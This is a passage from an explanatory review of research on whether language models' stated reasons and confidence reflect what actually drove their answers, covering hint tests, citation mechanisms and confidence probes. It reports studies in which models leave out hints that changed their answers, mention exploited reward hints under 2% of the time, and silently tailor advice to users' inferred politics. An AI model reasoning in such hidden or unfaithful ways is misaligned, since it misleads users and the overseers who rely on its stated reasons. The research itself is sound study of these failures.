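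r = [(average change for mentioned words − average change for the rest) / s] × √(q(1 − q))

Here, s is the standard deviation of all the changes, and q is the share of inserted words that the explanations mention. Suppose the explanations mention 30% of the inserted words. Those words change the entropy by 0.12 on average, the others by 0.10, and s is 0.09. The score is then (0.02 / 0.09) × √0.21, or about 0.10.

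Sun and colleagues ran the test on 600 claims from each of two fact-checking collections, HealthVer (health claims) and DRUID (claims closer to everyday fact-checking). They compared CLUE with a plain prompt that asked the model to point out the conflicting or supporting phrases behind its uncertainty:

| Model and collection | Plain prompt | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
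| OLMo-2-13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo-2-13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

With the plain prompt, every score was negative, so the explanations tended to mention the words that made less difference. CLUE removed that tendency, but its best score, 0.102, is a weak correlation. At that score, whether an explanation mentions a word accounts for about 1% of the variation (0.102 squared) in how much the word mattered. On HealthVer, CLUE without steering scored close to zero. Steering raised every score, although 12 human raters slightly preferred the explanations written without it.

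Whether an explanation mentions an inserted word is also only a rough measure of that word's importance. An explanation may repeat the word only because it quotes the phrase around it, or may describe the word's effect without using it. For example, if the tester changes "opened in 1871" to "reportedly opened in 1871", and the explanation is that the source seems unsure of the date, the test counts this as a failure to mention "reportedly". Paraphrasing could therefore lead to a low score, and quoting could account for some of CLUE's gain.

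### Hints that change an answer

CLUE's explanation comes after the verdict and can only report on it. A chain of thought comes first, so it can also influence the answer. The most common test of whether a chain reports what influenced the answer uses a hint:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint towards another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
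3. Keep the cases where the model switches to C.
4. Count how many of those chains mention the hint.

The same test would work on a labeler. Suppose it labels the claim that the lighthouse is 40 metres tall "contradicted". The tester adds a line to the prompt saying that the site's editor considers the claim well supported, then runs the labeler again. If the label changes to "supported" and the written reason discusses only different ways of measuring towers, the reason leaves out what changed the label.

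*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who planted biasing features in prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed models' answers, but the models' chains of thought did not mention them. Those models predated reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off. When reinforcement learning had led a model to exploit hints for reward,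 its chains mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young tested the six kinds of hint on 12 open models, using 498 questions. The share of chains of thought that acknowledged an influential hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

In the same study, Young ran a keyword search on the models' thinking and final answers separately. About 87.5% of the thinking texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgment, although final answers are also much shorter than the thinking and leave most of it out. Either way, the gap matters for products because a reason displayed beside a label usually comes from the final answer.

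### What counts as acknowledging a hint

A chain of thought might begin "The professor suggests C, so let me check" and then argue for C on scientific grounds, mentioning the hint without presenting it as a reason for the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed an answer. A search for set phrases classified 74.4% of the chains as faithful, and the same search followed by a panel of three language models classified 82.6% as faithful. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, classified 69.7% as faithful.

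The gap was widest for hints that presented a person's opinion. The search with the panel counted 97.3% of those chains as faithful, and Claude counted 53.9%. Of the 2,034 chains, 883 were counted as faithful only by the search with the panel, and two only by Claude. So the classifiers agreed almost completely on which chains referred to the hint, but disagreed about whether referring to it was enough to make a chain faithful.

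The choice of classifier also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the panel and seventh with Claude. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 94.8% with the panel and 74.8% with Claude, while Anthropic's researchers found 39% using other prompts and an earlier version of the model. The percentages are comparable only when the same classifier produced them, and Young doesn't claim that any of the classifiers is correct. The stricter standard seems right for a reason displayed with a label, since a reader wants to know what the label depends on.

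Chance can also distort the count. Suppose a model chooses C in 30 of 100 runs without the hint and in 70 of 100 with it. If the hint only pushes the model towards C, about 30 of those 70 runs would have ended in C anyway, and their chains could leave out the hint without concealing anything. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) runs each question 200 to 500 times with each hint and without any, to measure a hint's influence as a change in answer rates. It tests three small models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

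### Preferences hidden in retrieved text

In most hint tests, the hint is a sentence in the user's message. Products that retrieve emails, notes or web pages can also expose a model to influences in that material. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested such influences on 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. In one scenario, the model advises on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt contains signs that the user is liberal or conservative. The signs are sometimes a plain summary of the user's views and sometimes raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer those views. The same text appears either in the user's message or as the result of a search tool.

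The researchers counted a chain as open only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. Mentioning the emails wasn't enough. If 50 of 100 answers follow the user's preference and the chains for 30 of those 50 state the decision, the rate of open tailoring is 30/50, or 0.6. The rate of silent tailoring is the other 20 out of all 100 answers, or 0.2.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came from a tool result than from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference than when the text stated it. Moving the text from the user's message to a tool result lowered the rate of open tailoring by 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B and by 0.08 for GLM 5.2. It raised the rate of silent tailoring for every model, by 0.03 to 0.21.

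Instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed that gap for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often tailored their answers to preferences in the user's message without saying so, which is no improvement. Telling the models that a system would monitor their reasoning had little consistent effect.

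Gema and colleagues kept only cases where the model took no firm side when it had no information about the user. This makes it more likely that the preference caused the answer, but some answers could have matched the user's side by chance. The result also depends on the judge. The reported figures come from Claude Haiku 4.5. A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, found open tailoring more often in every model but reproduced the main differences. A labeler that reads a user's files could favor what the user already believes while citing only the facts as its reason.

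### Whether an omitted hint makes the reason false

A chain of thought can leave out a hint and still report other parts of the model's reasoning accurately. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation spreads over billions of numbers, so any account of it in sentences leaves things out. They reproduced the usual result on three small models. When a model changed its answer after a hint was added, at least 80% of the chains didn't mention the hint. They then ran other tests on the chains that had failed.

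One of these tests replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the chain was contributing to the answer. In many settings, more than 20% of the chains that had failed the hint test passed this one, and in one setting 60% did. Another test retrains the model to forget a single step of its reasoning, then checks whether its answer changes when it responds without a chain. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains that the researchers could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

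#### Separating the hint's two routes

A hint can affect the answer directly, or it can change the chain, which then changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava separated the two routes by combining questions and chains from different runs. Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is as follows:

| Question shown | Chain supplied | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
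| With the hint | Written without the hint | 0.35 |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 0.45 |

The direct effect of adding the hint to the question is to raise the probability by 0.25. The indirect effect, from swapping in the chain written under the hint's influence, is to raise it by 0.35. In the main experiment, which used the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though these chains didn't mention the hint. So the chains helped determine the answers, rather than only justifying answers that were already fixed.

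A chain of thought can affect the answer without faithfully reporting what led to it. For example, a model might build a scientific case for C because a professor favoured C, without mentioning the professor. An explanation can leave out minor influences without misleading anyone, but a hint test keeps only the cases where the hint changed the answer. If a note from the site's editor changed a label from "contradicted" to "supported", a reader would want to know about the note even if every sentence of the stated reason were true.

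#### More attempts

Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They sampled 128 chains per question and calculated the probability that at least one of k chains mentions it. If n chains led to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the formula is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. If two of 10 chains mention the hint, the result is 0.2 for one attempt and 1 − 56/252 = 0.78 for five. Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 after 16 attempts with the professor hint, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. More attempts made little difference when hints were hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

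Zaman and Srivastava read the rising curve as a sign that the models' reasoning involves the hint in every run, but that the models mention it only in some. They argue that if models were faithful only by luck, the curves for the different hints would rise in similar ways. But a low starting rate could also explain the flat curves. If one chain in a thousand mentioned the metadata, 16 attempts would include a mention less than 2% of the time. Since a reader normally sees one explanation, the single-attempt rate is what matters for a product.

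The language model that judged whether chains mentioned a hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two tests using only chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

### Reasons that predict behaviour

If a labeler says it chose "supported" because the county page gives the year 1871, an observer can predict that changing the page to 1884 will change the label. If the label stays the same, the reason was wrong or left something out. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) use this kind of prediction as their test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. One argument for it is that newer models fall for planted hints less often, so hint tests have less to measure. They point out that Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had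 no viable dedicated evaluation of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Hints still changed answers in more than 10,000 of Young's runs on open models, most of them from 2025 and 2026.

Mayne and colleagues had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answer yes-or-no questions and explain their answers. A typical question described a patient and asked whether the patient had heart disease. A second model then predicted how the first would answer a question about a real patient who differed in at most two features. It made one prediction with the explanation and one without. The score, called normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

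NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the explanation raises prediction accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A score of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it made the predictions less accurate.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%. The explanations helped most on questions about diabetes (an average of 42.8%) and least on moral dilemmas (6.0%). No model could have scored 100%, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this inconsistency limited Qwen3-32B to 77.8%, more than twice its actual score of 35.6%.

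For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to do nothing, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle sounds reasonable, and a reader could tell that the answer depended on something else only after seeing the second answer.

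An explanation might help with prediction merely by being sensible, whoever wrote it. To check, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The average scores for the five families were:

| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
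| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations had more predictive value than substitutes in every family, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But the advantage is small. Another model's explanation gave 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the predictive value seems to come from explaining what a sensible model would do. The probes that Ashuach and colleagues trained on a model's own activations had at most a similarly small advantage.

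In a preliminary experiment from the same study, explanations were more helpful for predicting a model's answers to similar questions when the model had stated higher confidence in its original answer. If the same is true of claims in longer answers, the reasons given for "low confidence" labels are the least informative, even though readers most need help with those claims. This may be because a model that is unsure of an answer probably also answers similar questions less consistently, which makes it harder to predict with any explanation. Mayne and colleagues treat the result as a starting point. All their main tests used choices between two options, so nobody yet knows how well the method works for free text.

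### Reasons written for a given answer

When a system chooses a label and then asks a model to justify it, the model has to defend a conclusion it was given. Developers may do something similar when they create training data. If a model can't solve a problem, they show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it.

*Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* tests whether models can give sound reasons for a correct answer. The researchers gave models questions that require linking several facts, along with the correct answers, and compared the models' reasons with reference reasoning. The reasons often failed to match, even on questions the models could answer correctly by themselves. Common faults were missing facts, flawed arguments and irrelevant steps.

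Supplying the supporting evidence along with the answer substantially improved the reasons on HotpotQA questions with R4C annotations, but the improvement on MuSiQue was smaller and less consistent. A labeler that has retrieved a passage should therefore include it when requesting a justification, though this won't fix every fault. The comparison measures whether the reasoning is correct, so it tests support rather than faithfulness.

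These results also make a correct label weak evidence that the reason beside it is sound. The models in this study had the right answer and still argued for it badly. Checking a product's labels against a benchmark therefore does not test whether its reasons are equally good.

### Whether stated confidence matches internal confidence

A model's confidence wording can be unfaithful, just as its stated reasons can, and this is a separate issue from calibration. If a model writes "this is certainly correct" when its internal confidence is low, the wording misrepresents the model's internal state, even if the answer is right.

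Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compare the two kinds of confidence at each step of a chain of thought. A language model scores how decisive the wording is, from 0 to 1, and an estimator supplies the internal confidence on the same scale. The match for a step is:

F = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

They used three estimators. One averages the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Another combines token probabilities with the model's activations and carries confidence over from earlier steps. The third estimator samples ten new continuations from the same point and counts how many are consistent with the original step.

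Suppose the step "It must be C" scores 0.9 for decisiveness. If the token probabilities give an internal confidence of 0.85, the match is 0.95. If internal confidence is instead estimated from the ten new continuations, and only five agree with the step, it is 0.5 and the match is 0.60. The step would then express the model's confidence faithfully by the first estimate but overstate it by the second.

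Much the same happened in the experiments. Averaged over five sets of questions in mathematics, science, law and other fields, two of the models scored as follows:

| Source of the internal confidence | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.784 | 0.759 |
| Token probabilities and activations | 0.771 | 0.734 |
| New continuations | 0.660 | 0.674 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B scores as the more faithful model on two of the three estimators and as slightly less faithful on the third. The estimators also gave different results on whether decisive wording goes with high internal confidence. Across whole chains, the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.631 when confidence was estimated from token probabilities, but only 0.104 when it was estimated from new continuations.

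The correlations are more informative than the scores in the table. A model that always wrote with a decisiveness of 0.7, while its internal confidence varied evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, would score 0.90 even though its wording never varied with its confidence. The scores also depend on how the researchers convert each estimate to a scale from 0 to 1. For token probabilities, they divide the raw number by 8 and cap the result at 1, so a different divisor would change the score for the same model.

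Wording was also a poor guide to accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-8B's average decisiveness was 0.680 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where it answered 6.3% correctly. On legal questions its decisiveness was 0.666, and it answered 76.2% correctly.

Training models to reason at length worsened the match between how decisively they wrote and how confident they were internally. Gani and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version that other researchers had trained on long chains of thought. On graduate-level science questions, the trained version's decisiveness fell from 0.959 to 0.584 because its chains contained far more hesitation and self-correction. Its internal confidence fell only from 0.909 to 0.822 when measured by token probabilities, and rose slightly when the estimator also used activations. A reader who took "wait, let me check" as a sign of real doubt would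 often have been wrong. Some prompts had improved the match in ordinary models, including one that told the model it had good insight into its own confidence. In the reasoning models, these prompts raised accuracy but left the match almost unchanged.

Token probabilities may agree best with the wording partly because both depend on the exact words, whereas sampling new continuations tests whether the model would take the same step again. A "low confidence" label could therefore pass when a developer checks it against token probabilities but fail against repeated samples. Gani and colleagues suggest that a model may have no single internal confidence for its words to match.

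## What the model's internal computation shows about citations and confidence

Tests on inputs and outputs often can't show whether a model read a fact in a document or remembered it, and different estimates of a model's confidence can disagree. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record its internal computation and change parts of it to see what happens.

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of thousands of numbers that represents the token and what the model has computed about it so far. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each token's activation separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.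 Information moves only forward through the text, so a token's activation can't depend on anything that comes after it.

### Patching and steering

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *How Do LLMs Cite?*, by Ian van Dort and Maria Heuss, uses it to study what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cites a document. In one example, the model continues the text "The capital of Uganda is" with an answer, then either opens a bracket for a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop. In the "clean" run, the prompt contains a document stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. In the "corrupted" run, the document states an irrelevant fact in a sentence of the same form.

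The measure is the logit of the bracket minus the logit of the full stop. Suppose it is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. The researcher repeats the corrupted run, but overwrites one token's activation at one layer with its value from the clean run, and the measure rises to 1. The normalized score is the share of the difference that the patch restored:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.5

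A score of 1 would mean that this single activation fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 that it made no difference.

Patching also works in the other direction, by putting a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the citation depends on the original. The two directions can give different results. If citing requires both component A and component B, restoring A alone doesn't bring the citation back, but corrupting A alone stops it. If either component is enough, restoring A brings the citation back and corrupting A changes nothing, much as deleting one of two passages with the same fact changes nothing.

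Steering adds a chosen direction to an activation instead of replacing the activation. To find a direction for confidence, a researcher might take a model's average activation when it gives high confidence ratings and subtract its average when it gives low ones. If adding this direction raises the model's ratings, the direction has a causal effect on them. All these methods can push a model into states it would never reach by itself, so researchers need controls, such as making the same change at a neighbouring token.

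### Tracing claims to documents from the inside

Some methods use a model's internal signals to choose citations. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, MIRAGE.

The first step finds the words in an answer that depend on the documents. For each token, MIRAGE computes the model's next-token probabilities with and without the documents in the prompt, keeping the question and the earlier part of the answer the same. It measures the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P ln(P/Q) over all possible tokens, where P is the probability with the documents and Q the probability without them. If the documents raise the probability of "1871" from 0.1 to 0.9, and all other tokens are treated as one, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If they raise the probability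 of "opened" from 0.75 to 0.80, it is about 0.007. One version of MIRAGE keeps the tokens whose divergence is at least one standard deviation above the answer's average.

The second step traces each of those tokens to a document. MIRAGE finds the token that would have been most probable without the documents, say "1880". With the documents back in the prompt, it calculates a gradient for each document token, which is the rate at which a tiny change to that token would alter the gap between the probabilities of "1871" and "1880". It then cites the documents that contain the tokens with the largest gradients, for example the top 5% of tokens.

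The first step actually removes the documents, and because it removes them all at once, two pages with the same fact can't hide each other's effect. The model's memory can still hide a document's effect, so MIRAGE cites nothing for a fact that the model would have stated anyway, even if the model read it in one of the documents. The relative threshold causes unwarranted citations, because an answer written almost entirely from memory will usually still have a few tokens well above its own average. A second version of MIRAGE avoids this by setting a fixed threshold from examples that people have labeled. The gradients are weaker evidence than the removal because they describe the effect of tiny changes, while deleting a word is a large change.

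Qi and colleagues evaluated MIRAGE mainly by whether its citations support the answers. On short answers in five languages, the version without labeled examples agreed with human annotators 83.4% of the time, compared with 84.2% for an 11-billion-parameter entailment classifier working from machine translations. On longer answers by the model Zephyr 7B, MIRAGE's citations had an F1 of 45.6, compared with 30.6 for the model's own. For Llama 2 7B, the scores were closer, at 27.6 and 26.0. The evidence that the cited documents influenced the answers therefore comes from how the method works, not from these scores.

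In one of these answers, Zephyr wrote that people can prevent false alarms in a library by entering a code on a keypad. According to a retrieved document, a code stops the siren after a false alarm. Zephyr and the entailment classifier both linked the claim to this document, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count MIRAGE's result as a success because the document doesn't support the claim. But the claim's wording is so close to the document's that Zephyr may have misread the document, in which case MIRAGE missed the source of the error.

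#### Citations from one attention head

*Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous conference submission, derives citations from where a single attention head attends. The method has the model answer questions about 200 long documents, then selects a head whose most-attended token usually falls in the source sentence closest in meaning to the clause being written. It penalizes heads that concentrate on one sentence when no sentence matches.

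The model then answers new questions with no instruction to cite. For each clause, the method adds up the chosen head's attention to each source sentence and converts the totals into shares. The clause's score is the largest share minus the normalized entropy of the shares. This entropy is 0 when all the attention goes to one sentence and 1 when it is spread evenly. Suppose four sentences get shares of 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 and 0. The normalized entropy is 0.59, so the score is 0.01. This is above the threshold of −0.7, so the method cites every sentence with more than half the largest share, here the first two. If the four shares were equal, the score would be 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, which is below the threshold, and the clause would get no citation.

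On a benchmark of long documents, these citations had an F1 of 82.7 to 86.4 across four models. Matching sentences by meaning, tested on three of those models, scored 65.8 to 68.0. LongCite-8B, a model trained to cite, scored 72.0 with its own citations and 86.4 with those from its attention. Adding more heads made the results slightly worse.

A sentence can receive high attention without contributing to the claim. Later layers may not use what an attention head took from it, or may cancel it, and hundreds of other heads may supply the same information. A token's activation also contains information from earlier tokens, so a head that attends to the full stop after one sentence may be collecting a fact from an earlier sentence.

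The submission cites work by Wu and colleagues in which disabling "retrieval heads" substantially damaged models' recall from long texts. That shows the heads are important overall, but not that a particular sentence affected a particular claim. Checking attention against removal experiments gives better evidence of that. AT2 does this when it learns how much to rely on each head, and the large gain from learned weights in the OmniTrace tests shows how inaccurate unchecked attention can be. Researchers can also set the attention from a claim to a sentence to zero and see whether the claim becomes less probable. The F1 scores above don't show whether a sentence affected a claim, because GPT-4o produced them by judging support, and similarity in meaning had already determined which head the method used.

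### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss patched the model's components one by one to find out what makes it open the citation bracket. They found that many attention heads and MLPs contribute, in roughly three stages, and that no single component is responsible.

In the first layer, an MLP adds information to the word "Uganda" in the document, and the model then passes this information to "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in the clean and corrupted runs, yet patching the activation of "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the activation marks the name as also appearing in the document. In the middle layers, many components add to the signal or block it. Corrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring any single head typically brought back only 10% to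 30%. This pattern is expected when several conditions must all hold. Components in later layers then raise the logit of the bracket above that of the full stop.

Van Dort and Heuss report that the activation at the answer token ("Kampala") was not among the most decisive sites for the citation, although it should be crucial if the model cites a document because it took the answer from there. They conclude that citing relies heavily on matching names between the document and the question, and may run alongside the process that produces the answer. The answer token still has some effect, since they also describe a visible cluster of effects there late in the model, where the signals come together.

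The researchers then strengthened the components that promote citing, multiplying their outputs by 1.2. This restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Multiplying the outputs of the necessary components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 wrong citations. On questions that require several documents, strengthening the components raised the number of correct answers with exactly the right citations from 4 to 124 out of 6,808. These results suggest that a developer could make a model cite more often without making its answers depend more on the documents.

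The study tested one model with 8 billion parameters, using questions that share one sentence template and, in the patching experiments, a single document per prompt. The measure compares only two tokens, so a component that seems to promote citing may instead delay the end of the sentence. It is also hard to tell whether the model is matching a name or checking a fact, because the document that mentions Uganda is always the one that names its capital. Testing a document that mentions Uganda but not Kampala would separate the two. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they couldn't measure how much that process overlaps with the one that produces citations. Their results make post-rationalized citations more plausible in this model but don't show how common they are.

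### When a model forms its confidence

A model could work out its confidence only when asked, by going back over the question and answer, or it could form an estimate as it finishes the answer and retrieve it later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. The researchers showed the model a trivia question and its earlier answer, then asked it to choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings were informative, separating right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.71.

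The two important tokens in these experiments are the line break immediately after the answer and the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its rating. The request for a rating comes after the line break, so the activation at the line break can't depend on that request.

The researchers steered the model using the difference between its average activations for 25 answers with the highest rating and 25 with the lowest, all of them correct. Adding this difference at the line break raised the model's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect peaked at layers 21 to 25 for the line break and at layers 30 to 35 for the colon. Steering the token just after the line break had no effect.

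In a patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which drove the ratings down to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at the line break, at layer 25, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered effectively none (−1.4%). In a related test, replacing only the activation at the line break with an average partly disrupted the ratings.

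They also moved the line break's activation from one question to another. Giving a high-confidence answer the activation from a low-confidence one lowered its rating, and the reverse swap raised ratings. Swaps between answers with similar confidence controlled for general disruption. This is the best evidence that the line break carries information about confidence, because the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same.

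**Blocking attention.** Cutting the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, which suggests that the model doesn't work out its confidence at the colon. Cutting the colon's attention to the line break changed up to 21% of ratings when the prompt was short, but had no effect with the full prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens in between. Preventing every later token from attending to the line break did change 20% of ratings, so the information probably reached the colon through the tokens in between. Blocking only the direct route would have led to the wrong conclusion that the line break didn't matter.

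Kumaran and colleagues call retrieval from the line break the dominant mechanism but not the only one. Preventing all later tokens from attending to the answer changed 70% of ratings, and 40% still changed when the line break alone kept its access. The main results also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and on questions in mathematics and other subjects. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering, patching and swapping worked, but averaging the line break had no effect. Information about confidence was spread through the reasoning, so the model could get it elsewhere.

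#### More than token probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the stored confidence is only a record of how probable the answer's tokens were. They predicted the ratings from six summaries of those probabilities, including the mean, the minimum and the value for the first token. The mean log probability alone accounted for 8.4% of the variance in the ratings, and all six summaries together accounted for 10.0%. Adding the layer 40 activations at the line break accounted for another 38%.

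Steering, patching and averaging at the token just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word, also had no effect on confidence. The process that produces the rating therefore seems at least partly separate from the one that produces the answer. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the rating process as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The extra 38% is consistent with that, but it could also reflect how familiar the topic is. A linear regression on six summaries may also miss some of the information in the token probabilities.

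### Why stated confidence is too high

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of a model that inflate its confidence ratings. The researchers mainly used two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. They collected wrong answers, replaced each with the correct one in the prompt, and measured how much this shifted the model toward high or low ratings. They kept the cases where the correct answer sharply lowered confidence, and traced the components responsible for the difference.

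The components were mostly in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions. When the researchers removed the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, the preference for high ratings fell by 74% to 79%.

To find out what the components respond to, Zhao and colleagues tried other replacements on Qwen2.5-3B. In their example, the model has wrongly answered that Henry Feilden was an architect:

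| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Average change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Politician | −8.50 |
| Another wording of the correct answer | Political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | Board game | −8.68 |

Replacing "architect" with "board game" lowered the model's confidence about as much as replacing it with the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components express confidence in whatever answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. That conclusion applies to the cases they selected, where the correct answer made the model less confident. In cases where the correct answer raised its confidence, the ten most important components were entirely different.

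Steering the inflating components improved calibration. For Llama-3.2-3B on one set of questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.570 to 0.063 at one strength and to 0.020 at a slightly higher one. But between those strengths the Brier score, the average squared error of the ratings, worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. Since calibration was still improving, the ratings must have become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A standard statistical correction, which used only the model's ratings and not its internals, reduced the gap to 0.008. Steering is therefore more useful as evidence about what causes overconfidence than as a way to fix it.

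#### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two studies give compatible accounts of how a model produces a rating. Kumaran and colleagues found a state that forms after the answer and later reaches the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues examined the end of the prompt, where the components they identified could be raising the rating as the model turns that state into a number. Both studies include Qwen2.5-7B, so the two processes may well exist in the same model.

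The two studies differ on what the rating means. If it evaluated the answer, it should rise when the answer is correct and fall when it is absurd. But in the cases Zhao and colleagues selected, the correct answer lowered the model's confidence as much as an absurd one. Kumaran and colleagues tested only the model's own answers, so their experiments can't show whether the rating reflects an answer's quality or the fact that the model gave it. Moving an activation from one question to another transfers confidence whatever its basis. At most, both results support the claim that a rating comes from a real internal state, which contains some information about correctness and is biased towards the model's own answer.

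In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the model's stated confidence. Both probes worked, but the directions they used were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Miao and Ungar conclude that models contain good information about their accuracy but do not use it when they state their confidence.

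Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are usually almost perpendicular. Two probes with perpendicular weights can also give correlated results, because the activations are correlated. When Miao and Ungar found the directions by comparing averages instead, the similarity reached 0.26 when the model rated its confidence without answering, and fell as low as −0.63 when it answered and rated in one response. This is a reason for a product to request ratings in a separate prompt.

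*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) gives more direct evidence that models contain information about their accuracy that their stated confidence leaves out. Gemma 3 4B gave confidence ratings at the top of the scale 97.7% of the time, and its ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.554. The uncertainty in its first token had an AUC of 0.701, and probes on its activations reached up to 0.837. Cacioli then trained the model on 2,000 examples to state ratings based on its consistency over ten samples. The AUC of its ratings rose to 0.774, but almost all the ratings were either 5% or 95%, and the model's accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

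### A real rating with an invented reason

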